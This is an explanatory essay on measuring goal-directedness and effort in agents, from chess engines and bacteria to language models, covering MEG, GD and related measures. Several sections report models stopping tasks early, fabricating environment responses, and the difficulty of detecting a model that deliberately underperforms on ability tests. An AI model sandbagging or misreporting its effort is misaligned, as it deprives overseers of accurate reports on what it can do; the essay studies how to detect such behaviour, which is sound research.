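A more serious worry is that perfect play earns the maximum score only if there is a single optimal policy. This is correct. If k of n moves are equally good and the player always picks one of them, the best prediction gives each good move a probability of 1/k. The uniform policy gives it 1/n, so the ceiling is

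ln(1/k) − ln(1/n) = ln(n/k).

With 30 legal moves, a flawless player gets 3.40 nats if only one is good, 0.69 if 15 are good and 0.03 if 29 are good. The score measures evidence, so it is low in the last position, where a random mover would also choose well. The low score doesn't show that the player has stopped trying. The observer should therefore report the maximum possible score next to the actual one. The player with 0.33 nats at q = 0.4 has 65% of the 0.51 available.

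The highest possible score for an anti-optimal player depends in the same way on the number of worst moves. At q = 0.4, a player who always blunders scores ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, compared with 0.51 for a flawless player. The two scores are equal only when there are as many best moves as worst moves.

Near-ties are also a problem because they make the score more sensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose one of ten moves is worth 1, another is worth 0.999 and the other eight are worth 0. A player who always picks the best move scores ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the player picks a worthless move just 1% of the time, the score drops to about 1.54, because those mistakes keep β near 6, which barely distinguishes 1 from 0.999. Without the near-tie, the same 1% of mistakes would lower the score only to 2.22. An observer using engine values should check whether rounding away tiny differences changes the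 result.

### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give extreme examples of the problem of ties in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one, the mouse is in a grid without cheese. Every policy is optimal, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

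They argue that the definition is too permissive in such cases unless qualified, and that the answer for the black hole depends on how one models it. The calculation seems to handle both. If every policy has the same average utility, the only candidate prediction is the uniform policy, so MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the maximum here, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. It is more natural to say that such a grid provides no evidence about the goal, just as a chess position with one legal move provides none about the player.

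The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, a player trying to win a game would make many of the same moves as one trying to win it within 40 moves. MEG can distinguish these two goals only in positions where they lead to different moves, and the observer has to think of both goals before choosing those positions.

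They also object that the framework models a single decision-maker, although real agents respond to one another. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Working this out for both quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. Chess avoids some of this difficulty because the players take turns. An opponent that follows a fixed policy can be treated as part of the environment, but one that learns the player's habits cannot. A tablebase avoids modelling the opponent at all by assuming perfect replies.

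Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure how well a model fits a system and cannot measure an objective property of the system. MEG's designers could accept much of this, since they start from Dennett's intentional stance.

### Why accuracy needs a baseline

A simpler test compares the player directly with an optimal policy. Arghal and colleagues did this with a language model that moved through grids towards a goal square, and measured the share of its actions that were optimal. That share fell steadily as the grids grew and the walls became denser.

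Accuracy alone doesn't show how much evidence each action provides. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so a random mover is right half the time. In a narrow maze, only one of the four may be optimal, so a random mover is right a quarter of the time. By the formula for blunders, 75% accuracy gives 0.13 nats of evidence per move in the open grid and 0.55 in the maze. Accuracy could therefore fall from the open grid to the maze while the evidence for the goal rises.

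### Agents and devices

Random play is a weak baseline for testing a goal. Murphy's chess player that looks for checkmates, checks, captures and advances, in that order, would probably choose good moves more often than a random player. The goal of winning would then get a positive score, even though the simple rule predicts every move exactly.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison directly. They describe a system either as an *agent*, by the goal it pursues, or as a *device*, by how it responds to its inputs. Starting with equal odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. The agent description can be more probable because it can be simpler. Describing AlphaGo's policy network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

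Orseau and colleagues used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which served as the possible goals. A device chose its move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons, making a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 instead of picking the best one for each path. This avoids the upward bias that comes from fitting β to the same moves.

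The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The guessing column uses a probability of 1/4 for each step.

| Path | Guessing | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 34.7 | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps | 91.5 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 138.6 | 141.6 | 144.1 |

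The path to the blue balloon took almost twice the minimum of 36 steps, yet the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. The balloon was hard to reach, and no simple reaction to nearby squares would have led there. The agent description predicted the moves better than guessing by about 0.29 nats a step. This result suggests that even inefficient behaviour can be evidence of a goal.

Orseau and colleagues report a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, although both descriptions predicted it worse than guessing. With only two options, the probability shows only which description fits better, even if both fit poorly. An observer should therefore compare a goal with both random play and a simple rule.

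A player may also change goals partway. One path headed towards one balloon, then turned towards another. With a single goal, the agent description scored 92.1, much worse than the device description's 64.5. When the model allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description's score improved to 30.3. MEG for a single fixed goal would have the same weakness, so a player who strongly pursued two goals in turn could get a low score over a whole game.

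The two approaches also make different assumptions about mistakes. Suppose that one of ten chess moves is best, eight lose a pawn and one loses a queen, worth nine pawns. A player who picks the best move 90% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest will lose the queen about once in 90 positions. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy puts this at less than once in a trillion positions. The goal scores 1.43 nats under that policy, compared with 1.76 under the ε model, which describes this player exactly. For a human who rarely gives away a queen but often loses a little, the soft-optimal policy should do better, though it doesn't fit human errors perfectly in Regan's tournament data either. The observer should try both before concluding that a goal predicts poorly.

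The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. A device could be a complicated program that plans ahead, and with enough data such a program might predict the moves as well as a goal does. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, which is why they call their definition of agency relative.

### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask whether a player pursues a particular goal. They ask whether its policy looks like one that somebody would get by choosing a goal at random and then optimising for it. Their score is

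G = probability of getting the policy that way / probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random.

One toy environment has ten situations with four actions in each, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. If a policy came up once in a thousand draws of a random goal, its G would be about 1,049. In another version, the random goals reward only a few situations, which favours policies that plan further ahead.

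To allow for imperfect play, Xu and Rivera propose choosing a tolerance at random and then drawing a policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the best possible. A policy can therefore score well by being nearly optimal for many goals. In their larger experiments, they used trained policies instead, since training usually produces imperfect policies.

Calculating G exactly would require going through too many goals, so they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If there are equal numbers of each kind and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a goal, G = p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.9 gives G = 9.

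In the toy environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same situation forever, which optimised policies did less often. In a simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They concluded that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stayed put. They also trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations, and it could distinguish training on one or ten words per text from training on all of them. The training therefore left a trace in the activations, but this is only indirect evidence about goals.

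Even a perfect classifier would not show whether a chess player is trying to win, because G can be high for a policy that suits many goals other than winning. G is more useful as a preliminary test when the observer has no particular goal in mind.

### What the observer needs

MacDermott and colleagues note that calculating MEG requires access to the environment as well as records of behaviour, because the observer has to run other policies and see how well they do. They also warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments, and they ran their own experiments on a laptop. Chess endgames are an exception if the observer treats each move separately, because the tablebase already gives the value of every alternative. For positions with more pieces, an engine can estimate the values, with some error.

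The observer also has to choose which outcomes to measure and how finely. A player who cares only about finishing quickly may get a low score for winning and a high one for the length of the game, and an observer who measures only winning would miss the high score. If the observer records only whether the player won, draws and losses look the same. So a low MEG means the chosen outcomes provide little evidence of a goal, but other outcomes may provide more.

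Finally, the score depends on the situations the player reaches. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different kinds of position for the rest of the game. As with blunder counts, testing both policies on the same fixed set of positions removes this effect.

A fixed set of test positions still cannot show how the player would behave elsewhere. A program that has memorised the best move in each of them will get a perfect score without being able to play any other position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG again after changing the environment. They take the idea from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that adapt when the consequences of their actions change. In chess, the observer could announce that stalemate now counts as a win for the player who delivers it. A player pursuing a win should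 then start aiming for stalemates, while the program would keep playing its memorised moves.

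## Telling limited ability from weak effort

In the simultaneous exhibition described earlier, the bored grandmaster and the beginner concentrating hard might blunder equally often. Suppose both blunder in 25% of positions where the blunder share is q = 0.5. Both then have an avoidance factor of 3 and an MEG of 0.13 nats a move for the goal of winning. These measures don't account for what the player is capable of, so the beginner gets a low score despite doing everything a beginner can.

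Everitt and colleagues designed GD to include the player's ability:

GD = (actual − random) / (best achievable with the player's own abilities − random).

Each term is an average performance on the task. A player that uses its abilities fully gets a GD of 1, and one that does worse than random gets a negative GD. In the chess example, performance is the share of moves that are not blunders, which is 0.75 for both players and 0.5 for the random mover. If 0.75 is the best the beginner can do, the beginner's GD is 1. If the grandmaster could reach 0.99, the grandmaster's GD is 0.25/0.49, or about 0.51.

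Actual and random performance are easy to measure. The best achievable performance is hard to measure, because a player that never tries its hardest doesn't show it.

### Estimating the player's best

Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's ability from smaller tasks. In their simplest experiment, a language model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is equally likely to have any height from 5 to 10 cm. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

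With three blocks, a random pair averages 2 × 7.5 = 15.0 cm. All three together average 22.5 cm and the shortest averages 6.25 cm, so the best pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could average 16.0 cm with its own measuring ability but actually averages 15.6 cm. Then

GD = (15.6 − 15.0) / (16.0 − 15.0) = 0.6.

Measured against the best pair, the model would score only 0.6/1.25 = 0.48. It falls 0.65 cm short of that pair. Under GD, 0.25 cm of this shortfall counts as limited ability and 0.40 cm as unused ability.

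The estimate of 16.0 cm would come from a simulation:

1. Ask the model only for the height of one block, let it measure as much as it wants, and record its error. Repeat this many times.
2. Take the true block heights from one of the model's tower-building runs, and add to each an error drawn at random from the record.
3. Stack the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note their true combined height.
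4. Stack a random pair of the same blocks for the baseline.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and average the results.

For example, blocks of 9.0, 7.0 and 6.5 cm with errors of −0.4, −0.3 and +0.5 cm would seem to be 8.6, 6.7 and 7.0 cm tall. The simulated model would stack the first and third, making a tower of 15.5 cm when 16.0 cm was possible.

Reusing the blocks from real runs is important because chance variation in the blocks alone gives the average height of the best pair a standard error of about 0.34 cm over 30 runs with three blocks. That is more than a quarter of the gap between random and perfect choice.

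The other three tasks are about dividing blocks between two towers so that their heights are nearly equal. In the *cognitive effort* task, the model knows the block heights and only has to name the best arrangement. Five blocks allow just 15 arrangements. The subtasks test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it works out their heights and whether it picks the best one from a list. *Plan and execute* also requires the model to build the towers. During this task, the program replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia. The *combined* task adds the noisy measurements.

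### Eight models in spring 2025

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on three Gemini models from Google, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. The newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult.

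Most of the eight models fell short of a GD of 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

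Taking fewer readings can be sensible when building the tallest tower, because a model only needs to know which blocks are tallest, whereas estimating a height requires a precise number. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured two of four blocks four times each and the others once, and built the tallest possible tower. GD does not penalise this, because it measures height, not the number of readings. Taking fewer readings usually failed, though, since most models did not choose the best blocks.

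With three blocks, even careless measuring has little effect on the result. A model that reads each block once and stacks the two with the highest readings would build stacks averaging about 16.13 cm. If it could measure perfectly when it tried, its GD would still be 0.90. More blocks or noisier readings would make the same carelessness easier to detect.

GD also differed from success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built the towers about as well as their subtask results predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build a given arrangement, but they did no better than the other models on the whole task, so their GD was lower.

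The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness depends partly on the model and not only on the task. This is plausible, but eight models from three companies are a small sample, and all four tasks involve stacking blocks.

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change one model's effort directly. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block tower, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, mostly with five blocks. Neither prompt explains how to measure better, so the model's usual results cannot depend on ability alone. However, a model that does less after reading that its answer doesn't matter may simply be following the instruction. Everitt and colleagues add that even with the encouraging prompt, performance stayed far below what the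 model's abilities allowed. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the same model was close to full GD on this task.

### When the estimate of ability is wrong

GD is only as accurate as its estimate of the player's best. If the task requires an ability that no subtask tests, the estimate will be too high and full effort will look weak. Suppose the model in the invented example sometimes mixes up the blocks' names when it stacks them, and 15.6 cm is its true best. The simulation would still give 16.0 cm, and GD would be 0.6 instead of 1. Everitt and colleagues read the logs to check for this problem and found that the models nearly always knew how to approach the task, though in the three two-tower tasks they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best.

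Combining skills may take a separate ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, concludes that agents which carry out most individual steps correctly often fail the task as a whole. Some of these failures occur because errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will complete all 20 only 36% of the time. The simulation accounts for this accumulation by drawing an error for every subtask, but it doesn't account for errors that become more common because the model has to keep track of several things at once.

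Everitt and colleagues tested part of this explanation with the Gemini models. They led each model through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, so it had to handle at least as much text as in the whole task. The models still generally did better than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation is not the full explanation. But the experimenters were still deciding what the model should do next, so the test doesn't rule out that the models were bad at managing the task rather than unwilling to work at it.

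The opposite mistake is to underestimate the player's ability. If the simulation gives 16.0 cm and the model averages 16.1 cm, GD is 1.1, which should be impossible. The excess could be due to chance, or the model may have had time in the larger task to notice and correct its mistakes. The model may also have tried less hard in the subtasks.

A player that slacks equally on the subtasks and the full task is harder to detect. Suppose a model could average 16.2 cm but measures so carelessly in both that its subtask results predict 15.6 cm, which is also what it achieves. Its GD is 1 despite its carelessness. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. Their finding that models do relatively better on small tasks supports this assumption, but it doesn't show that models do their best on them. Repeating the subtasks with encouraging prompts and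 keeping each model's best results would make the assumption safer.

GD is also unstable when the player's best is hardly better than random. Suppose random play averages 15 cm, and a model that could average 15.1 cm averages 15.05 cm. Its GD is 0.5, but an error of 0.05 cm in the model's measured average could change that to 0 or 1. An observer should report the denominator in centimetres beside the score, and give no score when the denominator is about as small as its margin of error.

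### Unfinished work in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of GD on models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from two benchmarks with long tasks, neither of which calculates GD.

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,050 simulated business tasks made up of linked activities. On the shortest tasks, models submitted 2.4% of their failed final answers after meeting less than a quarter of the task's separate goals and using less than half of their permitted tool calls. On the longest tasks, the share was 54.0%.

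This resembles the behavior of the 2025 models that stopped measuring too soon. The unused tool calls show that the models were allowed to continue, but they may have lost track of what remained to be done. Other failures do not look like early stopping. On the longest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the separate goals on average but completed none of the tasks. Liu and colleagues did not use each model's results on isolated activities to predict how well it should do on whole tasks, so their data cannot separate failures of ability from failures of effort.

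Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tried to rule out limited ability as an explanation for failure by keeping each piece of work easy. In their main experiment, a model had to find between 10 and 100 distinct items in a software project, such as files that match a description. GPT-4.1 mini completed only one of 36 tasks, and 88% of its submissions were duplicates, though it would have looked persistent to an observer who only counted submissions.

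When the program prevented the model from stopping early, the model completed three tasks and the share of duplicates hardly changed. Cai and colleagues then used a program that stored earlier submissions, removed duplicates and moved repeated searches on to new pages. With the same limit on steps, the same model completed 26 of the 36 tasks. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, improved from 11 tasks to 25. Much of what looked like weak effort was therefore poor record-keeping, although the program was also doing part of the models' work.

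Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks. Adding a checklist to the prompt did not help, which is weak evidence against low effort as the cause, since a reminder should help an agent that is merely careless.

### Tests that watch for giving up

Some tests are designed to measure effort directly, without estimating ability. Everitt and colleagues asked eight models to build a tower from 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. Average tower height matched the order of GD scores for five of the models, but not for the three Gemini models. A model might also give up because it reasonably expects the tower to fall again.

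The height-estimation task is a similar test. Psychologists measure motivation by how long people continue as the reward for each further step shrinks, and in this task each new reading of a block improves the estimate less than the one before. Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and requested the same measurement over and over, so Everitt and colleagues used the median number of readings, because a few such runs would inflate the mean.

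A player stuck in a loop can look just like one that is trying hard. One way to tell them apart is to count only steps that make progress, as Cai and colleagues did by requiring distinct items. Another is to make repetition useless, for example by telling the player that every further reading will match the last. A player trying to learn the height should then stop, while one stuck in a loop will probably keep taking readings.

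A player can also keep to one approach without making much effort. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people who could choose their own goals. The people explored gradually, while most of the models either kept using a single solution they had found or did surprisingly badly.

The amount of text a language model writes is a poor measure of how fully it uses its abilities. Many models now have a setting for how much they reason, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the settings on tasks that each model solved at every level. Higher settings used far more text without any gain in success. The setting is more useful for estimating the denominator of GD, since an observer can test the subtasks at every level and keep the best result.

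Researchers can also ask a model how motivated it is. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation before and after each task, and compared the ratings with the models' performance, effort and choices between tasks. Such ratings can be evidence of effort only if they predict what the model goes on to do.

### Persistence and plasticity

Biologists face the same problem with organisms that they cannot ask or instruct. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure two properties of an organism's path towards a goal. *Persistence* is its tendency to move towards the goal after a disturbance:

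P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the share that would go towards the goal by chance.

The formula also works for chess. If any move that isn't a blunder counts as good, a player with blunder rate r has G/N = 1 − r, and a random mover with blunder rate q has R = 1 − q. Then P = 1 − r/q, which is the fraction of the random mover's blunders that the player avoids. A player who blunders 5% of the time when q = 0.4 has a persistence of 0.875.

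Persistence is therefore the GD of a player with unlimited ability. Suppose the same player blunders only 2% of the time when solving such positions one by one without a clock. Using this result as the benchmark instead of perfect play gives a GD of 0.35/0.38, or 0.92.

Lee and McShea applied their measure to *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them. Persistence was about 0.04 over most of the channel, meaning that about 52% of moves were towards the chemical. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touch, in 40 trials. Persistence was mostly between 0.08 and 0.47, and it was clearly higher within about four grid steps of the source, where the person could feel the heat. Outside that range, low persistence doesn't indicate weak effort, because the person couldn't tell which direction was right. Calculating persistence separately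 for each distance separates moves made where the person could feel the heat from moves made where they couldn't, much as subtasks do for GD.

*Plasticity* is how efficiently the organism reaches the goal from different starting distances. Lee and McShea plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line and divide 1 by its slope. An organism that always goes straight to the goal has a plasticity of 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the researchers drew the finishing line, and the person scored 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against concluding that bacteria are better at this than people, because the two experiments were so different.

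The bacterial figures include only bacteria that arrived while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea expect little bias from this, but long paths from distant starting points are the most likely to be missing, which would flatten the line and make plasticity look higher. The measure also misses some wasted effort. A player that always wanders for 20 steps and then heads straight for the goal has a plasticity of 1, because the delay raises the line without making it steeper.

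Persistence and plasticity can disagree. A player that zigzags towards the goal in tiny steps has high persistence and low plasticity, while one that drifts aimlessly between rare direct bursts has low persistence and high plasticity. The zigzagging player fits the description of one that tries hard but lacks skill. This pattern is only suggestive, because both measures also fall when the player cannot tell where the goal is.

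### Several numbers for each goal

Shimi, who had earlier proposed focus as a measure, later proposed four numbers for each possible goal in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*. *Generalization* is how often the system reaches the goal across many environments, corrected for goals that random actions reach easily. *Efficiency* compares the number of steps it takes with the fewest possible. *Explainability* is how closely its actions match those favoured by a policy trained for the goal, which need not be very good. The fourth number is the goal's complexity. Shimi also compares predictions based on the goal with those of a simple mechanical model.

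A weak player that tries hard might score low on generalization and efficiency but high on explainability, so this profile could distinguish limited ability from weak effort where a single score would not. Nobody can calculate the profile for a real system, though, because it requires the system's complete behaviour in every environment.

A commenter also raised a more basic objection to the formulas, that Shimi had not shown any of the numbers to be a sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to a question. Explainability also depends on an arbitrary zero point, because it divides the value an action gives up by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 8, the error is 0.2. Adding 90 to every value leaves all preferences unchanged but reduces the error to 0.02. Shimi accepted the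 criticism. GD avoids this fault, because adding a constant to every outcome's value or multiplying all the values by a positive number doesn't change it.

### Showing the player a better method

If a player fails because it doesn't know how to do better, teaching it should help. A beginner with two rooks against a lone king may play fifty moves without giving checkmate. The observer can demonstrate the standard method, in which the rooks take turns driving the king back one row at a time, and then set up the ending again. If the beginner now uses the method, they were probably trying before but didn't know how to win. For the tower task, the observer could tell the model that averaging four readings halves the typical error.

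The new method should take no more work than the old one, because otherwise a player might reject it to save effort. The observer should also check that the player can carry out the new method when asked to do only that. If the player can but still goes back to its old moves, lack of knowledge is no longer a good explanation. The player may be making a weak effort, or it may have a goal that the better method does not serve.

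The test does not work on a chess engine that cannot learn from a demonstration. If its programmer added the method to the code, the observer would be testing a different player.

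## Telling noise from a different goal

Demonstrations and easier tasks can explain why a player falls short of winning, but only if winning is its goal. A player that scores close to the random mover may have no goal, may have a goal that nobody has tested for, or may switch between goals that cancel out when an observer averages its games. Murphy's tournament included enough strange players to show how similar these cases can look.

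### Engines with odd aims

In his paper for the Association for Computational Heresy, Murphy wrote many of the players to pursue something other than winning. The expected scores below are calculated from the printed ratings using the Elo formula, so actual results between two players may differ.

| Player | Aim | Rating | Expected score against the random mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| worstfish | Give the opponent the best possible position | 189 | 0.19 |
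| pacifist | Avoid checkmates, then checks, then captures | 287 | 0.29 |
| generous | Offer the opponent as much material as possible | 343 | 0.36 |
| no_i_insist | Force the opponent to take the material | 378 | 0.41 |
| random mover | None | 439 | 0.50 |
| suicide_king | Bring the two kings close together | 447 | 0.51 |
| min_oppt_moves | Leave the opponent as few legal moves as possible | 597 | 0.71 |

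All of these players except the random mover choose their moves for a reason. Worstfish uses Stockfish, on its lowest difficulty setting, to evaluate the position after every legal move, then picks the move that is best for the opponent. It was one of the slowest players in the tournament and had the lowest rating.

Opposite aims can produce almost the same rating. Using statistics from hundreds of millions of games, the "safe" player favours squares where its pieces usually survive, and the "dangerous" player favours squares where they usually die. Their ratings are 351 and 350. Another pair, "survivalist" and "fatalist", uses the ratio of survivals to deaths, and both are rated within one point of the random mover. These four players choose at random with weighted odds, so their preferences may be weak, but their ratings would not show that they have any preference.

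A player that is trying to win can also have a rating close to the random mover's. "blind_yolo" sees which squares are occupied but not by which pieces. A neural network guesses the position, Stockfish chooses a move for the guessed position, and the player makes a random move if that move is illegal. Its rating is 489, only 50 points above the random mover's and more than 100 below that of min_oppt_moves, which doesn't distinguish checkmate from stalemate.

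An observer who tests only the goal of winning could easily miss the pacifist's goal of avoiding captures, but testing that goal directly can reveal it. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, of which four are captures and none gives check. The pacifist chooses uniformly among the other 26. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts the moves than uniform chance does, so the goal of avoiding captures scores ln(30/26), or 0.14 nats a move. After 40 such positions the total is 5.7 nats. A random mover would avoid captures in all 40 only about once in 300 attempts.

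### Why reliable failure is evidence of purpose

Lack of skill, lack of effort and noise usually pull a player's results towards the random mover's. They do not normally push the results below that level, because a player must be able to tell good moves from bad ones to choose the bad ones consistently. For example, a random mover facing 20 positions, each with a blunder share of 0.4, has about a one in 90 million chance of blundering in every one.

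This rules out random play, but it does not prove that the player wants to lose. The players that always take the first legal move on a list also rate well below the random mover, and they aren't aiming for any result. A false belief or a programming error, such as a reversed sign in an engine's evaluation, can also cause reliable failure. The observer should check whether the player still picks bad moves when those moves have nothing else in common, such as their position on the list or the type of piece.

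A player that loses on purpose looks different from a random mover only against opponents weak enough that the random mover sometimes wins or draws. Very timid opponents are also unsuitable, because they rarely checkmate anyone. Murphy found that the worst players mostly drew and almost never won, even against each other. The best opponent for this test is therefore one that attacks often but badly.

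A player that is trying to lose can also win by accident. In one game, suicide_king overlooked a checkmate and moved its queen to a square where worstfish's only legal reply was to capture it, which gave checkmate. Worstfish had failed to avoid this danger because Stockfish's search assumes that both sides will play strong moves, so its win is not evidence that it was trying to win.

### Giving MEG a sign

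When a player chooses between one good move and one bad one, its MEG is 0.69 nats whether it always picks the good move or always picks the bad one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the player's performance was an accident. They also describe a signed version, which makes the score negative when the player's average utility is below the uniform policy's, so always picking the good move scores +0.69 and always picking the bad one scores −0.69.

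With the unsigned score, an observer who had not thought of sabotage would still notice the bribed grandmaster, so it is better for discovering that a player's moves are related to winning. The signed score is a better measure of how strongly a player pursues a win, because reporting +0.69 for someone who is losing on purpose would be misleading.

The signed score is also better for short records, where a random mover's unsigned score is slightly too high on average. With two equally frequent kinds of choice, the positive and negative errors in the signed score cancel out. But a group split equally between players trying to win and players trying to lose could also average zero, so the observer should check individual players' scores as well as the average.

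The sign of the score doesn't matter when the observer searches for an unknown goal among candidates that include the opposite of each one. Reversing a goal reverses its signed score, so either the goal or its opposite has a positive score of the same size. When the goal is known, the simplest solution is to report the unsigned score with β, which is negative exactly when the player does worse than uniform chance.

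### A coin toss before each game

Both versions fail on the engine that tosses a coin before each game. Suppose each game has 40 decisions, each between one good move and one bad one, and the engine always plays the good move on heads and the bad move on tails. Over many games it picks the good move half the time in every position, so its pooled behaviour is uniform and its MEG is 0. If the observer separates the heads games from the tails games, each set scores 0.69 nats a move.

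The pattern is obvious within a single game, where all 40 moves are good or all 40 are bad. A random mover would do this about twice in a trillion games. A description that includes the coin gives each game a probability of 1/2, and uniform guessing gives it 1/2⁴⁰. The coin description is better by 27 nats a game, or 0.68 a move. The gain would be 0.69 a move if the description could also predict the toss.

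With more than two moves to choose from, MEG can be zero even when the pooled behaviour is not uniform. Suppose there are ten moves, one worth 1, one worth 0 and eight worth 0.5. The engine plays the best move half the time and the worst move the other half. Its average utility is 0.5, the same as the random mover's, so the goal of winning scores 0. A strange goal, under which the best and worst moves are equally valuable and the others are worthless, would score ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

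People can behave like this engine too. Suppose somebody bribes a grandmaster to lose half the games in a series. In each game the observer records ten positions with a blunder share of 0.5. The grandmaster blunders in 10% of these positions when playing honestly and in 90% when throwing the game, which averages 50%, the same as the random mover's rate. But the number of blunders per game has a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with 1.6 for the random mover. The observer should therefore look for clusters of games before averaging, starting with a plot of blunders per game.

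Sorting games by their quality and then scoring the same moves would create clusters where none exist. If a random mover makes ten such decisions in each of 100 games, about 38 games will contain more than five good moves. In those games, 66% of the moves will be good on average, and the goal of winning will appear to score about 20 nats in total, even though the mover has no goal. The observer can avoid this by sorting the games on their odd-numbered decisions and scoring the even-numbered ones. Under this procedure, the coin-flip engine still scores 0.69, and the random mover's score falls to about zero.

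If an engine tosses the coin before every move, its play contains no clusters. When it has only two moves to choose from, it is a random mover, regardless of how it works internally.

### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Repeating the same position allows another kind of comparison. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

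error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its answers vary but their average is right.

Hägele and colleagues tried several measures of error and found similar patterns with each. Squared error is the easiest to apply to chess. The observer writes a 1 for the chosen move and a 0 for each of the others, then adds up the squared differences from the correct list. In a position with four moves, one of them right, this gives:

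| Player | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays the same wrong move | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random mover | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 50% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong move | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise any of the three wrong moves | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

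The random mover has an error-incoherence of 0.5 however many moves there are. So does a player that splits its choices equally between the right move and one particular wrong move, even though this player has a favourite mistake and the random mover does not. Error-incoherence therefore cannot separate noise from a second goal that the player pursues only occasionally. The observer should also look at the wrong choices alone and check whether they are consistent with each other.

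Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, they took at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the team also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

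Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate test with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging groups of up to 32 answers made variance fall in inverse proportion to group size and left bias unchanged. Error-incoherence is therefore the share of the error that averaging enough attempts would remove.

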